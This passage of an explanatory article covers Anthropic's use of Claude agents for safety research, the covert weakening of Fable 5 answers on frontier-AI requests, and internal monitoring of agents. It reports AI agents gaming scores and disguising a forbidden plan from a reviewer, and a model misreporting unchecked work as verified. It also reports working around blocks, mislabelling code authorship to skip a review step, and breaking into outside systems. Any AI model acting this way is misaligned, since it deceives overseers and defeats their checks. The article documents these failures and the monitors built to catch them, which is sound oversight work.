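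For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety also proposed methods. Each worked for up to eight hours at $150 an hour, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as even. The agents could test and revise their methods, but the people had no chance to improve the proposals they submitted. The agents also scored about 150 methods, whereas people supplied about four ideas per failure. If the quality of both sides' ideas had followed the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about one. Part of that advantage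 is real, because a developer can use whichever method is best, but part of it is luck in the scoring.

Anthropic's headline comparison makes the difference look even larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also used the experiment to test whether it helps for a person to choose the direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. Once somebody has picked the problem and built the tests, a suggestion about method seems to add little. The agents weren't especially inventive, though. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

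A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others it copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these became a winning method. But the monitor also ran on Opus 4.8, and it partly relied on the agents' written reasoning, in which they often stated what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not be so open about it.

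In the part of the experiment most like a self-improvement loop, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

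Here, though, Petri provided the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so it was no longer an independent test. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. The work on subliminal learning suggests that a person could read all 2,400 examples and still miss a problem.

The experiment is good evidence that AI advice can help with safety problems that people already know how to measure. If a failure is new, or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect safety research to slow down as the failures get harder. An agent can test a fix for deception in short conversations within an hour, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. Capability research may then get faster feedback than safety research and progress more quickly.

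Capability work already gets most of the computing power that Anthropic uses for AI research. In a sample week in July, about 6% went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

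### Limiting what other developers can ask

Anthropic uses Claude to build Claude, but it limits how far other companies can use its best model to build theirs. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it has extra safeguards, some of which apply to the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models. Classifiers, which sort requests by topic, screen for work such as building the pipeline for a model's initial training, linking many computers into one training run, or designing AI chips. Anthropic didn't intend the classifiers to affect most other AI research.

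When Fable 5 detected a restricted request about biology or cybersecurity, it openly passed the request to an older model. When the request was about frontier AI development, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on his blog. Anthropic said it could weaken answers by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

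Anthropic's stated reason was that it might otherwise help other developers build systems as risky as its own, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also works against people who ignore the terms.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes an immediate backlash. Many critics objected to the secrecy. A user who receives a weakened answer can't tell it from an ordinary mistake, and may waste days on it. An outside researcher measuring Claude's ability to do AI research could also have published too low a figure. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he criticised Anthropic for applying its safety policies unevenly.

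Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic would continue to use its top model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. A proposal on Willison's blog would reverse the policy. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier work, and everyone else would have access to it. The argument is that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That doesn't seem to follow, because a rival could use the model to overtake its maker. The rule might still slow progress, since no laboratory could use the leading model to extend its own lead. But it would also give the most help to the companies that Anthropic was worried about.

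Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the limit visible, but kept it. Under the revised system card of 11 June, a restricted request in Claude's apps goes to the latest Opus model and the user sees a notice. Software that calls Fable 5 directly receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has arranged for another model to answer.

This deals with the secrecy but not with Howard's objection. Other companies can still get design advice from Opus 4.8, the model that ran the August experiment, so they lose roughly the difference between the two models. The limit also does nothing to prevent a faulty successor at Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code.

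### What people still check

Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on the claude.ai website.

The June system card gives some idea of the problems the human reviewers face. It reports these faults, among others, from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5 at Anthropic. Claude searched the records for the faults.

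| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an instruction or a required step | 4 |
| Invented details | 3 |

In one case, Claude told a user that it had verified a rebuilt revenue report "end-to-end", but it had never run the report, which failed as soon as the user ran it. In another, Claude monitored a software release and reported no errors because it was searching for only one type, while 77,000 errors of another type built up. The user found several mistakes in Claude's later account of the incident just by noticing that parts of it didn't make sense.

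In another case, a user asked Claude to help merge some changes, and Claude followed an instruction in its memory files to label its work as the user's. Anthropic requires two approvals for code written by an agent but only one for an engineer's own code, so the label would have removed the second approval. A permission check blocked the attempt. If the amount of review depends on who wrote the code, the agent must not be able to change the authorship label.

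Other programs check the agents' work. In August about 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Raj reports that a second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person, so human reviewers can catch only the problems in transcripts that the automated ranking selects.

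People also have to check the tests. One of Anthropic's standard tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In 2026 the company found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the times. When it repeated the test on a single type, Mythos Preview's average speed-up rose from 42 to 61 times. Most tests in the same set have become too easy to show whether a model is approaching the danger threshold for automated research.

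People also decide whether to release a finished model, relying on tests of its behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for such behaviour. Ghaffary reports that it also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'.
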